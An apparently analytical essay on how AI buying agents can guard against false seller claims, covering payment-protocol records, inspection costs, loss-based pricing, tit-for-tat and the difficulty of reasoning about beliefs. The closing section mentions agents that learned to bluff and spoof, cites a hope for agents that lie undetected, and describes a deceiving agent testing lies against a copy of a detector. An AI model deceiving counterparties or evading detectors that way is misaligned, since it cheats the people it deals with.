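In a dispute, these documents are evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". They can show that the owner authorised the purchase and that the seller agreed to the terms. If the order includes the words "serviced this year", the seller can't later deny having made the claim. The signature therefore establishes $C_{ab}\,p$, the communication that a lie requires. It doesn't show whether the seller believed the claim was false ($B_a \neg p$) or intended it to be believed ($I_a B_b p$), or whether the service took place.

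AP2 does not prescribe what the seller's order contains. The sample order in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* has fields for the product's title, price and return policy, but not for its condition. If the seller's agent mentions the service only while negotiating, the signed order may have no record of it. The buyer's agent should therefore ask the seller to put important claims into the order. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which explains how to use AP2 within a wider commerce protocol, describes the order mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds, so neither is meant to protect the buyer from a false description.

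Card companies are working on similar records. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes a framework that American Express published in October 2026 for recording what a customer told an agent to buy. The company also plans to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error, but says they may not be able to claim if their instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. The framework had no live integrations at the time. EMVCo, which manages card payment specifications, has proposed its own records of what consumers authorise and may develop "know your agent" checks, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*.

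In these frameworks, "intent" means what a customer wants an agent to do. The intention in BIC's definition of a lie is what the seller wants the buyer to believe, and a record of the customer's instructions contains no evidence about that.

Even the question of who is speaking was still partly open in 2026. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance wrote that who or what is on the other end of an agent's transaction was still unresolved. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that NIST, the American standards institute, was looking for basic requirements for identifying agents and establishing who had delegated authority to them.

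A signed credential from the workshop would be better evidence of a service than the seller's signature, because the workshop has less to gain from the sale. But it proves only that the workshop made the claim. The buyer's agent must still decide whether the workshop is honest and keeps good records.

### When to pay for an inspection

Inspection can settle whether the claim is true. Escrow can then protect the buyer's money, because a third party holds the payment until the seller has met a condition. *VCAP-AP2 Binding* (Stone, 2026) proposes adding escrow to AP2 so that sellers are paid after verified delivery. This is one company's proposal, not an agreed standard. Proof of delivery would show only that a machine arrived, so the buyer would also need to make payment depend on an inspection.

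Inspections cost money, and how much one is worth depends on why the seller's last claim was false. In the invented market, the seller's next claim was 80% likely to be true after a proven mistake, 50% after a proven lie, and 53% if the buyer's agent didn't know the reason. Suppose the price is €850, a machine is worth €1,000 with a service and €600 without, and an inspection before payment always reveals the truth. The table shows the agent's best choice and expected gain:

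| Cost of inspection | After a proven mistake | After a proven lie | Reason unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | Inspect (€100) | Inspect (€55) | Inspect (€59) |
| €60 | Buy without inspecting (€70) | Inspect (€15) | Inspect (€19) |
| €90 | Buy without inspecting (€70) | Refuse (€0) | Refuse (€0) |

When an inspection costs €20, the agent should always inspect, so it gains nothing by distinguishing lies from mistakes. At €60, an agent that knows the seller made an honest mistake can skip the inspection and expect €10 more than if it had inspected. At €90, the same knowledge is worth €70, because an agent without it would refuse a good deal. The definitions are therefore most useful when inspections are expensive.

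An inspector cannot verify some claims. The seller's agent may say that it won't accept less than €900, or promise a refund that it doesn't intend to pay. These claims are about the seller's intentions, so checking the machine cannot show whether they are true.

### Pricing the risk from past losses

An agent could also accept that some claims will be false and pay less for every machine, much as an insurer sets premiums. In the invented market, 20% of strangers' claims that a machine has been serviced are false, and each false claim costs the buyer €400. The average loss is €80 per claim, so the agent should pay at most €920. The agent reached the same limit earlier by considering the different kinds of seller, but this method needs only a record of past losses.

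This method works well under three conditions:

- **Many similar deals.** After 10 purchases, the typical error in the estimated failure rate is about 13 percentage points, or €50 per machine. After 1,000 purchases, it is about €5.
- **Small stakes.** A company that buys hundreds of machines can absorb a €400 loss and recover it through lower prices. A company that makes one very large purchase has no other deals to spread the loss over.
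- **Visible outcomes.** If buyers never notice half of the missing services, the failure rate appears to be 10%. The agent then sets its limit at €960, which is €40 too high.

A buyer of cheap, standard spare parts probably meets all three conditions. It can ignore its suppliers' states of mind as long as their conduct doesn't change, but a seller like the con man with the flour mill will wait to cheat until the stakes are higher.

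If a buyer offers all strangers the same price, a cheat can't escape it by changing its identity. But an informed and honest seller then gets at most €920 for a serviced machine instead of €1,000, even though its claim is always true. If half of these sellers leave the market, the average value of a machine claimed to be serviced falls to about €893, which gives the rest more reason to leave.

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can adjust their behavior instead of their prices. Ramchurn and colleagues describe tit-for-tat, a strategy in which an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, tit-for-tat earned more on average than more selfish or more generous strategies.

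An agent that plays tit-for-tat needs no theory of its partner's beliefs, but it responds to an accident as it would to a betrayal. Suppose two such agents exchange spare parts every week, and one accidentally sends a faulty part. The second agent retaliates the next week, the first retaliates the week after, and they continue to take turns. If the second agent could establish that the fault was an accident, it could forgive the first, and both would do better.

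### The cost of reasoning about beliefs

The definitions are themselves difficult to apply exactly, because an agent needs a model of what the speaker believes and what the speaker wants others to believe. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a million possible worlds, and the agent must also represent which of these worlds each party considers possible.

Once such a model exists, checking whether it contains a lie is quick, because a program only has to search the worlds and the links between them. Deciding whether any model fits a given description is much harder. For standard logics of belief with two or more agents, this problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the description grows. BIC includes a logic of this kind, so its worst cases are at least as hard.

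This result concerns the logic in general. Heidenreich leaves open the narrower question of how hard it is to reason about a strategy for lying, and whether the difficulty would stop agents from using one. Even if such reasoning proved hard, buyers would have limited protection, since a liar needs only one easy opportunity.

The substitutes also vary in how much computation they need. The cautious judge's rule needs little, because with $n$ arguments the process ends within $n$ rounds. But Ramchurn and colleagues warn that some voting rules that force people to tell the truth make the calculations intractable.

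Heidenreich also describes a trade-off between correctness and usability. Logicians used whatever operators they needed to make their definitions correct, while people who built definitions into agents chose simple operators and lost some accuracy. He discusses one of Sakama's simpler versions from 2012, which builds on the negotiators' lists of lies and bullshit. A speaker starts with a body of knowledge $K$, leaves out a part $J$ and adds a set of statements $I$ from those lists:

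$$(K \setminus J) \cup I$$

A speaker that leaves something out and adds nothing is withholding information. When a program is the speaker, it can apply these definitions without belief operators, because $K$ is its own knowledge. A hearer cannot do the same because it has no access to the speaker's $K$.

The hearer can simplify in a different way. In the invented market, the buyer's agent applied Bayes' rule to four kinds of seller and used no modal operators. The agent's designer used the definitions to decide which kinds of seller to distinguish and what evidence to look for. An agent built this way avoids most of the computation, but it will misjudge any seller that doesn't fit any of the four kinds.

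### Recognising lies and planning them

A program that can recognise a lie can also help to plan one. Sarkadi and colleagues' procedure, for example, could help a wary buyer or a dishonest seller. Heidenreich hopes for agents that lie and avoid detection while also "being able to detect dishonesties of others".

Keeping the definitions out of agents would do little to prevent deception. Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agents learned to bluff, and trading programs learned to spoof, without any definition of deception.

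A working detector is more dangerous than a formula if a deceiver gets hold of it. Suppose it catches 90% of lies, and a seller's agent can test ten differently worded lies on its own copy before sending one. If the detector's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will pass. The buyer could make this testing much harder by keeping the detector private and not revealing why it rejected an offer, but an honest seller whose claim was wrongly flagged would then not learn what to correct.
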